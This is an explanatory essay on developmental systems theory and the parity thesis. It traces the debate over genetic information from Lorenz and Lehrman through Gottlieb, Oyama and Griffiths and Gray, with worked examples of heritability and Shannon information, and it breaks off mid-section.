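# Developmental systems theory and the claim that genes have no special status in development

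## Genes, development and two meanings of information

Developmental systems theory (DST) is a position in biology, psychology and philosophy about how organisms develop and what they inherit. Its supporters hold that each generation rebuilds the organism from a set of interacting resources, of which genes are one kind. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz include chemical gradients in the egg cell, nests, parental care, habitats and cultures among the others. Everyone in the dispute agrees that genes don't build an organism alone. They disagree about whether anything justifies calling genes the cause of a trait, the program for it or the information behind it, when the trait always needs a great deal besides genes.

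The psychologist Susan Oyama began the argument in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), and most philosophers of biology know it in the form that the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray gave it. They accept that genes are indispensable but deny that any sound notion of cause or information puts genes in one class and all other developmental resources in another. This denial is called the parity thesis, and Stegmann points out in *Varieties of Parity* (2012) that it has several versions.

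Developmental systems theorists object to treating genes as the special cause, controller or information source of development, a practice that can be called gene privilege. Examples are easy to find in print. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *On genetic information and genetic coding*, cites a widely used developmental biology textbook that describes the inherited information for development as "encoded in the DNA sequences of the chromosomes". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1970 of a genetic program that governs development, and Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, consider his view the consensus since the mid-century merger of genetics with Darwin's theory.

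### From DNA to protein

Part of the case for gene privilege rests on molecular biology that both sides accept. DNA is a long double-stranded molecule built from four bases, adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T), whose order is called its sequence. In the molecular sense, a gene is a stretch of DNA. Artiga (2024) notes in *Biological Information* that classical geneticists instead used the word for whatever made the difference between one form of a trait and another.

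Cells use DNA to make proteins in two main steps. In transcription, the cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, a related molecule with uracil (U) in place of thymine. In translation, a structure called the ribosome links amino acids in an order determined by the order of bases in the RNA. Each group of three bases, a codon, corresponds to one amino acid or to a signal such as "stop", and the genetic code is this table of correspondences. Four bases taken three at a time give 64 codons for only 20 amino acids, so several codons can stand for the same one. For example, CGU and CGC both correspond to arginine, while AGU corresponds to serine. A mutation from AGU to CGU therefore replaces serine with arginine in the protein, while a mutation from CGU to CGC leaves the protein unchanged.

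So DNA does code for something in a plain but limited sense. Griffiths (2017), in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution*, observes that the genetic code specifies only the linear order of amino acids. No codon corresponds to a hand or to a fear of snakes, and he likens describing higher levels of organisation in the code to writing literature in map coordinates. A biologist who wants to say that DNA codes for a hand therefore needs some justification beyond the genetic code.

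Even the order of amino acids depends on more than the gene's sequence. In animals and plants, the first RNA copy of a gene usually contains segments that the cell cuts out (introns) between segments that it keeps and joins together (exons). This process is called splicing, and the cell can do it in more than one way. From a copy with exons 1, 2 and 3, it may produce an RNA with all three or one with only 1 and 3, and the two will yield different proteins. Griffiths and Hochman emphasize that signals from the environment can alter splicing and so change the protein's sequence. The example also gives the other side some support, because, as Griffiths himself reports, certain DNA sequences inside the introns raise or lower the chance that the cell will drop a given exon.

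In DNA methylation, the cell attaches small chemical groups to the DNA. These leave the sequence unchanged but often reduce or block transcription of the gene they sit on. When the cell divides, it copies the pattern of these groups along with the DNA. This helps a liver cell and a nerve cell of the same animal remain different although their DNA is the same. Methylation is a favourite example in the literature on DST because it affects what the DNA does without being part of the sequence.

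An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and its phenotype is its observable properties, including size, shape and behaviour. The dispute over whether genes have a special status is mostly about how genotype leads to phenotype. This process is much longer than the one from DNA to protein, and the role of resources other than genes is harder to overlook in it. For example, nest temperature determines a crocodile's sex, which is part of its phenotype, with intermediate temperatures producing males and extreme ones producing females.

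### Why interactionism leaves the question open

Interactionism is the view that every trait results from both genes and environment. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, describe it as a rejection of gene-centrism and of the idea that genes alone determine traits. Robert, in *Embryology, Epigenesis, and Evolution* (2004), says that no one honestly believes genes could carry out development by themselves, and Griffiths and Hochman call interactionism a truism. Oyama responds to the objection that DST therefore attacks a position no one defends. In a passage that Griffiths quotes in *Fearless Vampire Conservator*, she imagines an exasperated reader who accuses her of beating a dead horse, and replies that the horse must be "a phantom horse with a thousand incarnations", since it keeps getting up to kick her.

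Her reply has some force, because interactionism is a claim about what a trait needs, not about what each of those things does. A player piano needs both its punched paper roll and its bellows, yet it would be reasonable to say that the roll fixes the tune and the bellows merely supply power. A biologist can accept interactionism and still think of genes as the roll and of warmth, food and parental care as the bellows. Agreement that both are necessary doesn't support either side, so anyone defending gene privilege has to show that genes relate to the rest of development roughly as the roll relates to the rest of the piano.

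Nor does it help to ask how much of a trait is due to each. The usual statistic for this purpose is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic variation. In the simplest case, where genetic and environmental differences are independent and their effects add up, it is

heritability = V(G) / (V(G) + V(E))

where V(G) is the variance due to genetic differences and V(E) the variance due to environmental ones. Take a field of plants whose heights have a genetic variance of 4 and an environmental variance of 4. Heritability is 4/8, or 0.5. Sow the same seeds in a greenhouse with nearly uniform soil and light, so that the environmental variance falls to 1, and heritability rises to 4/5, or 0.8. The genes have not begun to work any harder in any single plant. Griffiths and Hochman give the general form of this point: researchers can raise heritability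 by choosing a population with similar environments and lower it by choosing one with similar genotypes, and neither choice alters the causal role of genes in the growth of the trait. The number is also a poor guide to how easily a change of environment would change the trait. In the greenhouse a different fertiliser, given to every plant alike, might make them all taller.

Yet people still infer that a trait will be hard to change when they learn that genes have something to do with it. Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, notes that they do so despite obvious counterexamples, such as genetic diseases that doctors treat with drugs or diet. He thinks Oyama found an important part of the reason. On her account, people hear that genes are instructions while other causes are mere material, and they assume that an instruction is tied to its outcome in a way that a temperature is not. The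 philosopher Philip Kitcher, also a critic of genetic determinism, disputes this explanation. Griffiths sets that dispute aside and argues for the narrower claim that no defensible definition of information applies to genes but not to other causes of development.

### Smoke, sentences and a fair coin

Whether that is so depends on what "information" means, and the word has at least two meanings. Smoke carries information about fire because someone who sees smoke can work out that there is, or was, a fire. This is causal information, and it requires only a reliable correlation between the states of two things. The sentence "There is a fire in the kitchen" carries what philosophers call semantic, or intentional, information. It is about a fire even when there is no fire and the sentence is false. Griffiths explains why it is hard to get semantic information from correlation alone. A signal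 cannot both correlate and fail to correlate with its source, and it cannot correlate with a source that does not exist. People, however, can think and write about phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

The mathematics of causal information goes back to the engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948 studied how well a receiver can recover a message sent over a noisy line. His basic quantity is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about the state of a variable X:

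H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible state x, the sum runs over all the states, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two states with a probability of ½ each. The logarithm of ½ to base 2 is −1, so the entropy is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, as there is nothing to be uncertain about. Mutual information is then the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

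I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a closed door, and a lamp outside shows green for heads and red for tails. If the lamp never fails, anyone who sees it knows the result. The remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is 0, and the lamp carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the coin. If a loose wire makes the lamp show the wrong colour in a quarter of the tosses, at random, the probability of heads after a green light is ¾. H(X|Y) is then −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼), or about 0.81 bits, and the lamp carries about 0.19 bits. If the colour is unrelated to the toss, H(X|Y) is 1 bit and the lamp carries no information about the coin.

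If an electrician now crosses the wires, the lamp shows red for every head and green for every tail. The mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for the lamp that never failed, because an observer who has learned the pattern can still recover every toss. An observer who took green to mean heads would be wrong every time, but the formula does not account for such errors. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the coin carries as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin, although the influence runs only from coin to lamp.

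Artiga uses animal signals to show how Shannon's sense of information differs from what biologists usually seem to mean. A vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about an approaching snake, but the snake carries none about the call. The call is inaccurate if there is no snake. Not everything in nature is a signal, whereas almost any physical system carries some information in Shannon's sense, usually a great deal. The distinction between the two kinds of information is open to dispute. Artiga cites recent work that finds a theory of semantic information already present in Shannon's approach, and other work that tries to build one by combining correlations with biological functions. Still, most of the argument about genes takes the distinction for granted.

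Genes carry information about phenotypes in the causal sense, but this is unremarkable. Among organisms raised in similar conditions, differences in genotype often correlate with differences in phenotype. Among genetically similar organisms, differences in food or temperature often correlate with differences in phenotype too. Griffiths and Gray based their argument for parity on the fact that either genes or environment can be treated as the source of variation while the other is held roughly constant.

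People who speak of a genetic program appear to mean more than correlation. Some evolutionary psychologists describe the genome as a program with branches that specify how to develop in different circumstances. Griffiths gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that stunts the limbs of children exposed to it in the womb. If the program were only causal information, one of its branches would have to be "when exposed to thalidomide, grow rudimentary limbs", because human genomes reliably lead to that result under those conditions. Nobody describes the genome this way. People regard the stunted limbs as a departure from the program, so the program has to be something development can fail to match, something like a sentence that can be false.

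The example is better evidence about how people talk than about genes. DNA may still have semantic content, and the ordinary way of speaking may be right. But a defender of gene privilege then needs to identify the physical or biological facts that give this content to DNA and not to a methylation pattern or the temperature of a nest. Griffiths shows why this matters by comparing the crocodile's nest with a supposed "gay gene". Away from crocodile eggs, a mound of rotting vegetation at a certain temperature has no connection with maleness, and no one thinks it does. But someone who thinks of the gene as an instruction to be gay will still think of it that way when its carrier is straight.

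## From the critique of instinct to The Ontogeny of Information, 1953 to 1985

The dispute about genetic information began as a dispute about instinct. In the 1930s and 1940s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, which studies animal behaviour as a product of evolution. They compared behaviours across species much as anatomists compare bones. Lorenz's pupil Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958) cites Lorenz's work on the courtship postures of 16 duck species as evidence that instinctive movements are constant.

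When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she hooks it with her bill and pulls it back in, and every greylag does this in nearly the same way. Lorenz called such a sequence a fixed action pattern. On his early view, as Browne describes it in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, the goose inherits the pattern in her genes and it unfolds from within as she grows. An animal could learn other things, but experience couldn't alter the instinct itself. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* adds that he also denied that flexible or intelligent behaviour evolves out of instinct, even though he thought evolution was largely gradual.

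The ethologists relied heavily on the deprivation experiment. A researcher would, for example, raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it still sang the usual song, they considered the song innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* points out that Lorenz and Tinbergen had other evidence too. Fixed action patterns appear whole once triggered, and sometimes appear without the usual trigger. A critic of innateness therefore had to do more than find fault with one experiment.

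### Lehrman's objection

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published his critique of Lorenz in 1953. He agreed that inexperienced animals can perform the behaviour typical of their species, but he objected to the word "innate" because it conflates two claims: that natural selection explains why a species has a behaviour, and that the behaviour will develop whatever the surroundings. A behaviour can be an adaptation and still depend on the environment at every stage of its development. Selection favours animals that develop useful behaviour in the conditions in which they normally grow up. If those conditions always include warmth, gravity and the sound of the animal's own voice, development can come to rely on them. In a 1970 passage that Griffiths and Stotz quote, Lehrman wrote that selection picks out genomes that produce the right animal "in a normal developmental environment",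 by a "devious" path that may include experience.

A deprivation experiment therefore supports a much narrower conclusion than Lorenz drew. The songbird that never heard another bird still had light, food, a perch and its own voice. Its song shows that it didn't need to hear other birds, but doesn't show what else it needed. Tinbergen came to agree, and in 1963 he wrote that researchers could state the result correctly only negatively, by naming the part of the environment that did not matter. He also called the label "innate" harmful to research.

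Some of Lehrman's evidence came from rats. Psychologists who believed that maternal behaviour was inherited pointed to females that grew up alone and still cared for their first litters. But a rat alone in a cage handles food and bedding and licks her own body, and Lehrman thought this might prepare her for motherhood. Bernard Riess raised females on powdered food, with nothing they could pick up and carry. When he later gave them nesting material, they failed to build normal nests. Herbert Birch put wide rubber collars on young females so that they couldn't lick their hindquarters, and took the collars off shortly before they gave birth. Most of these mothers neglected their pups or ate them.

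Lorenz disputed the nest-building case, citing Eibl-Eibesfeldt's finding that rats with no experience of nesting material built nests when tested in their home cages, where they already had a regular sleeping place. Riess had moved his rats to a strange cage, where rats explore before they do much else. Later experimenters had trouble repeating Birch's result. These experiments are therefore poor support for Lehrman, though his logical point about adaptation doesn't depend on them.

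Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963) also complained that the critics had broadened the meaning of "experience" from learning to any stimulus that acts on the organism. He agreed that no behaviour matures without experience in this broad sense, but said that no ethologist had ever claimed otherwise. The complaint is fair, but in making it he conceded a lot to the critics, because people who hear that a behaviour is innate usually conclude that its development needs nothing in particular from outside.

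### Gottlieb's ducklings

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found a clearer case than the rats in Peking ducks, a domestic form of the mallard. A duckling that hatches in an incubator and has never met an adult duck will approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard mother's call rather than one playing a chicken's. The preference is innate by the ethologists' test. But duck embryos begin to call a few days before they hatch, so a duckling kept from its mother in an incubator can still hear itself and its neighbours.

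Gottlieb opened the shell at about this stage, coated the membranes of the embryo's voice organ with surgical glue so that it couldn't call, and kept it apart from other embryos. After each duckling hatched, he recorded which of two loudspeakers it approached. The mute ducklings no longer reliably chose the mallard call over the hen's. Mallard mothers call at a little under 4 notes a second and hens at a little over 2. When Gottlieb played mute embryos a recording of duckling calls at about 4 notes a second, they hatched with the normal preference for the mallard rate. Recordings at about 2 or 6 notes a second didn't have this effect.

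It is hard to attribute the result to the surgery, since the embryos that heard the recordings had undergone it too. The deprivation experiment had not distinguished dependence on experience from learning, and here the two differ. The preference depends on the duckling hearing its own peeping, but the duckling hasn't learned it in any ordinary sense, because the peeping is not an example of its mother's call. Anyone who looked only for opportunities to learn would have missed the role of the peeping.

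Gottlieb's experiments showed that a behaviour can be universal in a species, useful and present at the first opportunity, yet still depend on a quite specific stimulus. They don't show that genes matter less than Lorenz believed. Embryos make the sound themselves, with a voice organ that their genes helped to build, and all normal mallards hear it. Muted ducklings were also still interested in maternal calls. Work of this kind led Gottlieb to a general view of development that he called probabilistic epigenesis. He wrote, in a sentence quoted by Griffiths and Stotz, that the cause of development is "the relationship of the components, not the components themselves", so the effect of any one factor depends on what has happened to the organism before.

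### Lorenz's innate information

Lorenz had an answer to cases like this before Gottlieb published them. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), he conceded to Lehrman that no behaviour as a whole is innate, and applied the word to information instead. He reasoned that the information behind an animal's fit to its surroundings could come from only two sources, learning during the animal's own life and natural selection among its ancestors.

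The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with calluses. People develop calluses where their hands rub against things, so the calluses reflect what has happened to those hands. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground, so that pressure can't have caused them. On Lorenz's account, the information about where the pressure will fall is in the genome, because selection put it there.

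Lorenz redefined the deprivation experiment to match. The experimenter now withholds only information about one feature of the animal's world, rather than all experience. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, attack rivals with red bellies. If a male that has never seen a rival attacks a red-bellied dummy at first sight, Lorenz concludes that the information "rivals are red below" was innate. If it doesn't attack, he draws no conclusion, because the experimenter may have withheld the stimulus that sets off an attack or, in words that Senchuk quotes in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (1986), the "building stones" needed to carry out the blueprint in the genome.

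Lorenz's reply rests mainly on this contrast between blueprint and building stones. A builder needs bricks, but the bricks don't determine whether he builds a chapel or a garage. Lorenz wrote that "the hereditary blueprint contained in the genome" rules development, while environmental circumstances are necessary but don't direct it. He could therefore accept every dependence that Lehrman or Gottlieb discovered and treat the factor involved, such as a mallard embryo's voice, as another brick.

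Yet Gottlieb's recordings fit the comparison with bricks and a blueprint badly. A builder needs enough bricks, but the exact pattern of their delivery matters little. The ducklings needed sound in a particular temporal pattern, and that pattern was related to the preference they developed. Lehrman had a more direct objection, which Senchuk also reports. The parts of a blueprint are arranged like those of the building, so a line on the paper corresponds to a wall, but the genome does not have a part that corresponds in this way to each part of the animal.

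Senchuk imagined a case to show that the redesigned test can also mislead. Suppose red spots form on the inside of an eggshell only at certain outdoor temperatures, and the embryo learns to peck at them. After hatching, it pecks at red seeds at first sight. A researcher who tests the hatchling will call this innate, although the chick learned it from spots that depended on the weather. Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but it needs only to be possible, because he is denying that the test can prove innateness. He adds that nobody has an independent way to find out how rare such cases are.

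A story that Browne takes from Mayr is better evidence for Lorenz. In one river system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, male sticklebacks have been black for about 8,000 years. Given a choice between a black male and a red-bellied one, local females still chose the red one five times out of six. A history of selection for red explains this preference well, since the females can't have learned it from the males around them and it has no evident use where they live.

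Browne separates three things that Lorenz had combined: where a trait came from, what the trait is information about, and how genes help produce it in a growing fish. The preference for red originated in an environment with red males, and an ethologist can use it as evidence of that environment. It doesn't follow that the fish or its DNA contains a statement about red males that directs development. Nor does it follow that whatever selection has shaped must reach the next generation through DNA, an assumption that Griffiths and Gray later attacked. A water flea that detects predators grows defensive armour, and its offspring may grow armour too without having met any predators. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the offspring's armour would count as innate on Lorenz's definition, although the mother did not transmit it through a difference in DNA sequence.

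### The code and the program

Lorenz could speak of information in the genome so easily in 1965 because molecular biologists already did. The English biologist Francis Crick had defined the word in a 1958 paper on how cells make proteins. Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, explains the problem Crick wanted to solve. Cells contain thousands of different proteins. If each needed its own enzyme to put its amino acids in order, that enzyme, also a protein, would need another, and so on without end. Crick proposed that the order of bases in DNA or RNA determines the order of amino acids, which lets the same machinery make every protein. He also proposed what he called the central dogma, that information can't pass from a protein to another protein or back to DNA or RNA. He used "information" to mean only "the precise determination of sequence."

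Crick's most direct evidence came from the tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of RNA in a protein coat. The biochemist Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat took two strains whose coats differed in composition, separated coat from RNA, and put the RNA of one strain into the coat of the other. He then infected tobacco plants with the hybrids. The new virus particles had the coat of the strain that supplied the RNA, with no trace of the borrowed coat. This is a real asymmetry between two necessary components, and supporters of parity have to account for it. Philosophers later used Crick's definition as the starting point for measures of how specific a cause is.

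Lorenz used "information" more broadly than Crick's definition allows. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, he says that a species gains information about its environment by a process much like induction and stores it in the genes, which geneticists have therefore "aptly described as 'coded information'". But the geneticists had meant information in Crick's sense, which determines the order of amino acids, while Lorenz meant information about predators, mates and rivals.

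In 1961 biologists borrowed a second word from engineering, "program". The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod were studying how the bacterium *E. coli* digests lactose, the sugar in milk. The bacterium makes the necessary enzymes in quantity only when lactose is present. At other times a protein sits on the DNA next to the genes for these enzymes and blocks their transcription. When lactose enters the cell, a substance formed from it attaches to the blocking protein and loosens its hold on the DNA, and transcription begins. Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains both designs for proteins and a program that co-ordinates when the cell makes them. In the same year Mayr used the comparison with a computer to explain why an animal that migrates in autumn seems to act with a goal. He argued that this is no more mysterious than a machine following a program, since natural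 selection has built up the animal's program over time.

The genetic "code", a table of codons, can't explain why a liver differs from a brain when both have the same DNA, but a "program" of genetic switches might. Jacob and Monod had also shown a mechanism, so their claim rested on more than a metaphor. But the mechanism doesn't clearly support the view that genes are in control. DNA is one part of a loop in which sugar from outside the cell switches the genes on and the resulting enzymes break the sugar down, which tends to switch the genes off again.

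### Lewontin on dividing up causes

None of this stopped researchers from asking how much of a trait genes explain. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that their standard statistical method, the analysis of variance, can't answer that question for an individual. The method splits the differences within a population into a part that goes with genotype, a part that goes with environment, and a remainder, the interaction, which arises when the effect of one depends on the other. Take two plant genotypes with these invented heights:

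| | Cool greenhouse | Warm greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Genotype B | 20 cm | 20 cm |

B is taller in the cool and A is taller in the warm, so neither is simply the genotype for tall plants. If a grower has equal numbers of each and puts half of each in each greenhouse, both genotypes average 20 cm and the variance associated with genotype is 0. The total variance is 50, of which 25 is associated with temperature and 25 with the interaction between genotype and temperature. Genotype still makes a difference of 10 cm in each greenhouse, so the zero does not mean that genes have no influence on height. If the grower instead puts 90 per cent of each genotype in the warm, A averages 28 cm and B still averages 20. The variance associated with genotype is now 16 out of a total of 34, or 47 per cent, although each genotype responds to temperature exactly as before.

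Suppose a plant of genotype A grows 30 cm tall in the warm. It would have been 20 cm shorter in the cool, and a plant of genotype B would have been 10 cm shorter in the warm. Both statements are true and useful, but each compares the plant with a different alternative, and they don't divide its 30 cm into a share for genes and a share for warmth. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had made the same point in 1928 with an electrical comparison, as Senchuk notes. The strength of a current depends on both the voltage and the conductivity of the circuit, so it would be unreasonable to ask how much of the current is due to each.

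Lewontin wanted biologists to study the rows of the table, which geneticists call norms of reaction, over as many environments as possible. From a norm of reaction, biologists can predict how a change of environment will affect organisms with a given genotype, which they can't do from a percentage of variance outside the population in which it was measured. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the rows cross or diverge. Researchers have documented many such interactions between genotype and environment in animal behaviour, and they still argue about how far this applies to human behaviour.

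Lewontin's argument refutes one way of weighing genes against environment, but it doesn't refute Lorenz's idea of a genetic blueprint. The table would look the same if genotypes were plans and temperature merely affected how well the plant carried them out. Answering Lorenz required challenging the idea that development needs a plan at all.

### Oyama's argument

Ontogeny is the development of an individual, and in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) Oyama claims that information develops too. She begins with an assumption she finds on both sides of the nature–nurture debate, that an organism's order must have existed somewhere beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* describes preformation and epigenesis as two lasting ways of explaining how an individual gets its form. Preformationists held that the form is present at the start, in some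 early versions as a miniature animal inside the egg or sperm, while supporters of epigenesis held that it arises gradually. Biologists gave up the miniature long ago, but Oyama thinks the genetic plan is its successor, because if DNA already contains the animal in code, development only has to bring it out.

She argues instead that parents pass on the means of building an organism, not its form in any medium. These means are DNA, an egg with its internal structure and often a place to live, and none of them is a small or encoded version of the organism. Offspring resemble their parents because similar resources come together in a similar order, and each generation has to construct the resemblance again. The mallard's preference for its mother's call fits this description. It develops when an embryo with a certain auditory system hears a certain sound at a certain time. The preference is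 absent from the embryo's peeping, and there is no need to suppose that it lies ready-made in the DNA.

Oyama argues that what a resource contributes to development depends on the state of the organism it acts on, which is itself a product of earlier development. This is her answer to critics who might say that the resources must at least contain information. When a tadpole turns into a frog, for example, the same thyroid hormone makes the tail waste away and the legs grow, because its effect depends on what each tissue has already become. In 1975, looking back on his own work, the British embryologist Conrad Waddington made a similar admission about the signals that send embryonic cells down one path or another. Griffiths and Stotz quote his remark that the specificity "does not need to lie in the switch at all", because it may belong to the system that the switch acts on. If so, nobody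 could list the information in a gene or a hormone without knowing the developmental history of what receives it.

The same reasoning leads Oyama to spread control over the whole system. A computer program is separate from the machine that runs it, but in an embryo the activity of a gene depends on proteins already in the cell, which depend in turn on earlier gene activity, neighbouring cells and outside conditions. The important influence can shift from place to place during development. One of Oyama's chapter titles mentions "the Homunculoid Gene", after the homunculus, the little man that people once imagined inside the sperm. She means that biologists credit genes with the abilities of a small person who knows the plan, reads the situation and issues orders. This does not explain how an organised being emerges, which is what it was supposed to explain.

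Oyama also rejects the compromise that some information comes from genes and the rest from the environment, because it still assumes that an organism receives its form from a source and only adds a second one. She proposes redefining nature as the products of development and nurture as the processes that produce them. Under these definitions, it makes no sense to ask which contributed more to a trait.

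Oyama's collection *Evolution's Eye* devotes a chapter to the phenocopy, an organism in which an environmental shock, such as heat at a sensitive stage, produces the same abnormality as a known mutation. The mutation and the heat each disturb a process that was capable of producing the abnormality, so it would be strange to say that the abnormal form was in the gene in one animal and in the heat in the other.

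### What an opponent can still hold

A defender of genetic information can accept much of this. A bread recipe does nothing without an oven, gives a different loaf at high altitude and is useless to someone who can't read, but it is still a recipe, and the oven is not. Every message depends on its receiver, so DNA's dependence on its surroundings doesn't show that it carries no message. Oyama's reasoning is therefore stronger against the view that form sits complete in the genome than against the view that only says genes have the role of a message and temperature doesn't. Anyone who holds the second view would still have to explain what gives DNA that role, since a recipe gets its meaning from cooks who share a language. The way biologists talk doesn't settle the question, because they use informational terms for more than genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological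 Information*, they also describe hormones as signals and speak of the "positional information" that a cell receives from its neighbours.

Philip Kitcher has a more practical complaint, that neither Lewontin nor Oyama offers anything "aspiring researchers can put to work". Griffiths replies in *Fearless Vampire Conservator* that a substantial research tradition already exists. Gottlieb's work is a good example, because he had a reason to silence an embryo only if he didn't accept "innate" as an answer. But he may not have needed Oyama's view of information for this. Lehrman's advice to study development step by step would have been enough, and an experimenter can follow it while believing in genetic programs.

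Lorenz's question about fit is harder for Oyama to answer. The Olympic Peninsula females prefer a colour that suited their distant ancestors, and a full account of how each fish develops would still not explain why they prefer red. That explanation has to include selection, which can build up a complex adaptation only if something preserves small changes faithfully over many generations and can take a great many different forms. DNA does both extremely well, and the warmth of a nest does neither. Oyama can reply that selection acts on whole developmental processes, which include the nest. But an opponent who relies on this difference between DNA and the nest can agree with her about how an embryo grows, and no longer has to claim that the genome contains a blueprint or a little man.

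## Griffiths and Gray's argument for parity, 1994 to 1997

In 1994 Griffiths and Gray argued against the view that genes inform development while warmth and food merely support it. An opponent of Oyama could hold this view and still agree that DNA contains no plan of the animal. Griffiths and Gray argued that genes have no special place if "information" means correlation, the sense that scientists can measure. They also offered their own account of what passes from one generation to the next, and in 1997 they defended it against critics who wanted to keep more of the gene-centred picture.

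### Source and channel

A lamp that shows the result of a hidden coin toss carries information about the coin only while its wiring stays the same. The coin is the source of the signal, and the wiring is a channel condition, which must stay fixed. But an electrician can lay the coin heads up and look at the lamp to check whether the wires are crossed. The lamp then carries information about the wiring, and the coin is the channel condition, although the apparatus is the same.

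Griffiths and Gray saw the same freedom of choice in the study of development. In numbered form, their argument runs:

1. A trait carries causal information about a developmental resource to the extent that the two correlate while the channel conditions stay fixed.
2. Every trait depends on many resources, and an observer can let one of them vary while holding the others fixed.
3. Nothing in the theory of information determines which factor is the source. That depends on what the observer wants to find out.
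4. An observer can therefore treat any resource that makes a difference to the trait as the source, and treat the genes as channel conditions.
5. So causal information does not put genes in one class and all other resources in another.

Imagine a plant that has purple flowers only if it carries a certain allele, or variant of a gene, and also grows in the warm:

| | Cool greenhouse | Warm greenhouse |
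|---|---|---|
| Allele absent | white | white |
| Allele present | white | purple |

One botanist keeps all her plants warm, and half of them carry the allele. Before she looks at a flower, her uncertainty about whether the plant has the allele is 1 bit. Looking reduces it to 0, because the flower is purple if the plant has the allele and white if it doesn't, so the flower carries 1 bit of information about the allele. If she had kept her plants cool, every flower would have been white and carried no information about the allele. A second botanist has only plants with the allele and grows half of them warm and half cool. His warm plants have purple flowers and his cool plants have white ones, so each flower carries 1 bit about the temperature, although the chemistry of the petals is the same as in the first botanist's plants.

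If both factors instead vary independently, each with a probability of ½, a quarter of the plants have purple flowers and the uncertainty about colour is 0.81 bits. Flower colour carries about 0.31 bits about the allele and 0.31 bits about the temperature, which add up to 0.62 bits. Only someone who knows both factors can remove the remaining 0.19 bits of uncertainty. As with Lewontin's plant heights, part of the result depends on the combination of factors and can't be assigned to either one alone.

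Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. A botanist in a greenhouse can choose what to hold fixed, but in a wild population the factors vary regardless of what anyone wants to find out. If half of the wild plants have the allele and 90 per cent grow in the warm, flower colour carries about 0.76 bits of information about the allele and only 0.09 about the temperature. This difference is real, and no observer has chosen it. But if 90 per cent of the plants have the allele and half grow in the warm, the two figures are reversed. In this example purple flowers require both the allele and warmth, and the larger figure belongs to whichever is rarer in the population, which may or may not be the allele.

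The argument is therefore effective against anyone who thinks that correlation alone makes genes the information source of development. Its conclusion covers only the kind of information that resources carry, not the amount. A greenhouse with two temperatures can account for at most 1 bit of any difference between plants, while a long stretch of DNA has an enormous number of possible sequences. Griffiths and Gray's five steps also don't address semantic information, so someone who thinks that a gene is about a trait, as a sentence is about a fire, can accept every premise.

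### Standard environments and rotting acorns

In 1988 the philosophers of biology Philip Kitcher and Kim Sterelny had already proposed a way to talk of genes for traits without denying the role of the environment. On their view, there is a gene for a trait if replacing one allele with another at some place on a chromosome would change that trait in "standard environments". A gene therefore codes for a trait relative to an environment that biologists take as given. The view also implies that human genes do not code for stunted limbs, since a womb containing thalidomide is not a standard environment.

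The proposal is more modest than Lorenz's blueprint because it compares alleles with each other and doesn't require a gene to build anything on its own. Sterelny and Kitcher were defending the gene-centred view of evolution held by the British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who had argued along similar lines in 1982 that there could be a gene for reading without the alphabet being encoded in DNA. He reasoned that if a mutation causes a specific difficulty with reading, the ordinary allele is a gene for reading in a society that teaches children to read.

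Griffiths and Gray used the example of an acorn to object to defining the standard environment as the usual one. Most acorns rot, so if the standard environment is the one that most acorns meet, rotting is the standard result. Sterelny and Kitcher's definition would not imply that acorns have genes for rotting, because it requires a difference between alleles, and an acorn may rot whichever alleles it has. But it would imply, just as awkwardly, that oaks have no genes for height or leaf shape. No tree grows where most acorns land, so replacing one allele with another there makes no difference to either trait.

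A defender could instead call an environment standard if acorns grow into oaks there. This preserves the claim that there are genes for height, but only by choosing the environment according to the outcome that the genes were supposed to explain. A better answer, which doesn't depend on counting acorns, is that the standard conditions are those in which the ancestors of today's oaks grew up. Oaks exist today because some acorns in each past generation landed in places with enough water and light and became trees that produced acorns of their own.

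But the ancestors needed suitable soil and light as well as suitable genes, so the history of their success includes both. That history gives no reason to call the soil the background and the genes the message. A botanist could just as justifiably say that shade codes for a thin trunk relative to a standard oak genotype. Nest temperature would likewise code for a crocodile's sex relative to ordinary crocodile genes. Sterelny and Kitcher's definition still works as an account of what biologists may mean by "a gene for height", but it gives no reason to assign genes a role that temperature could not have.

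### What belongs to a developmental system

Griffiths and Gray used the same appeal to history in their positive theory. They needed a principle like this because DST appears to have no way of excluding anything from a developmental system. If the system includes everything that affects how an organism develops, it seems to include Elvis Presley, whose records affected the hair, clothes and courtship of many teenagers. A biological unit that includes Presley for some people and not for others would be of little use for studying human evolution.

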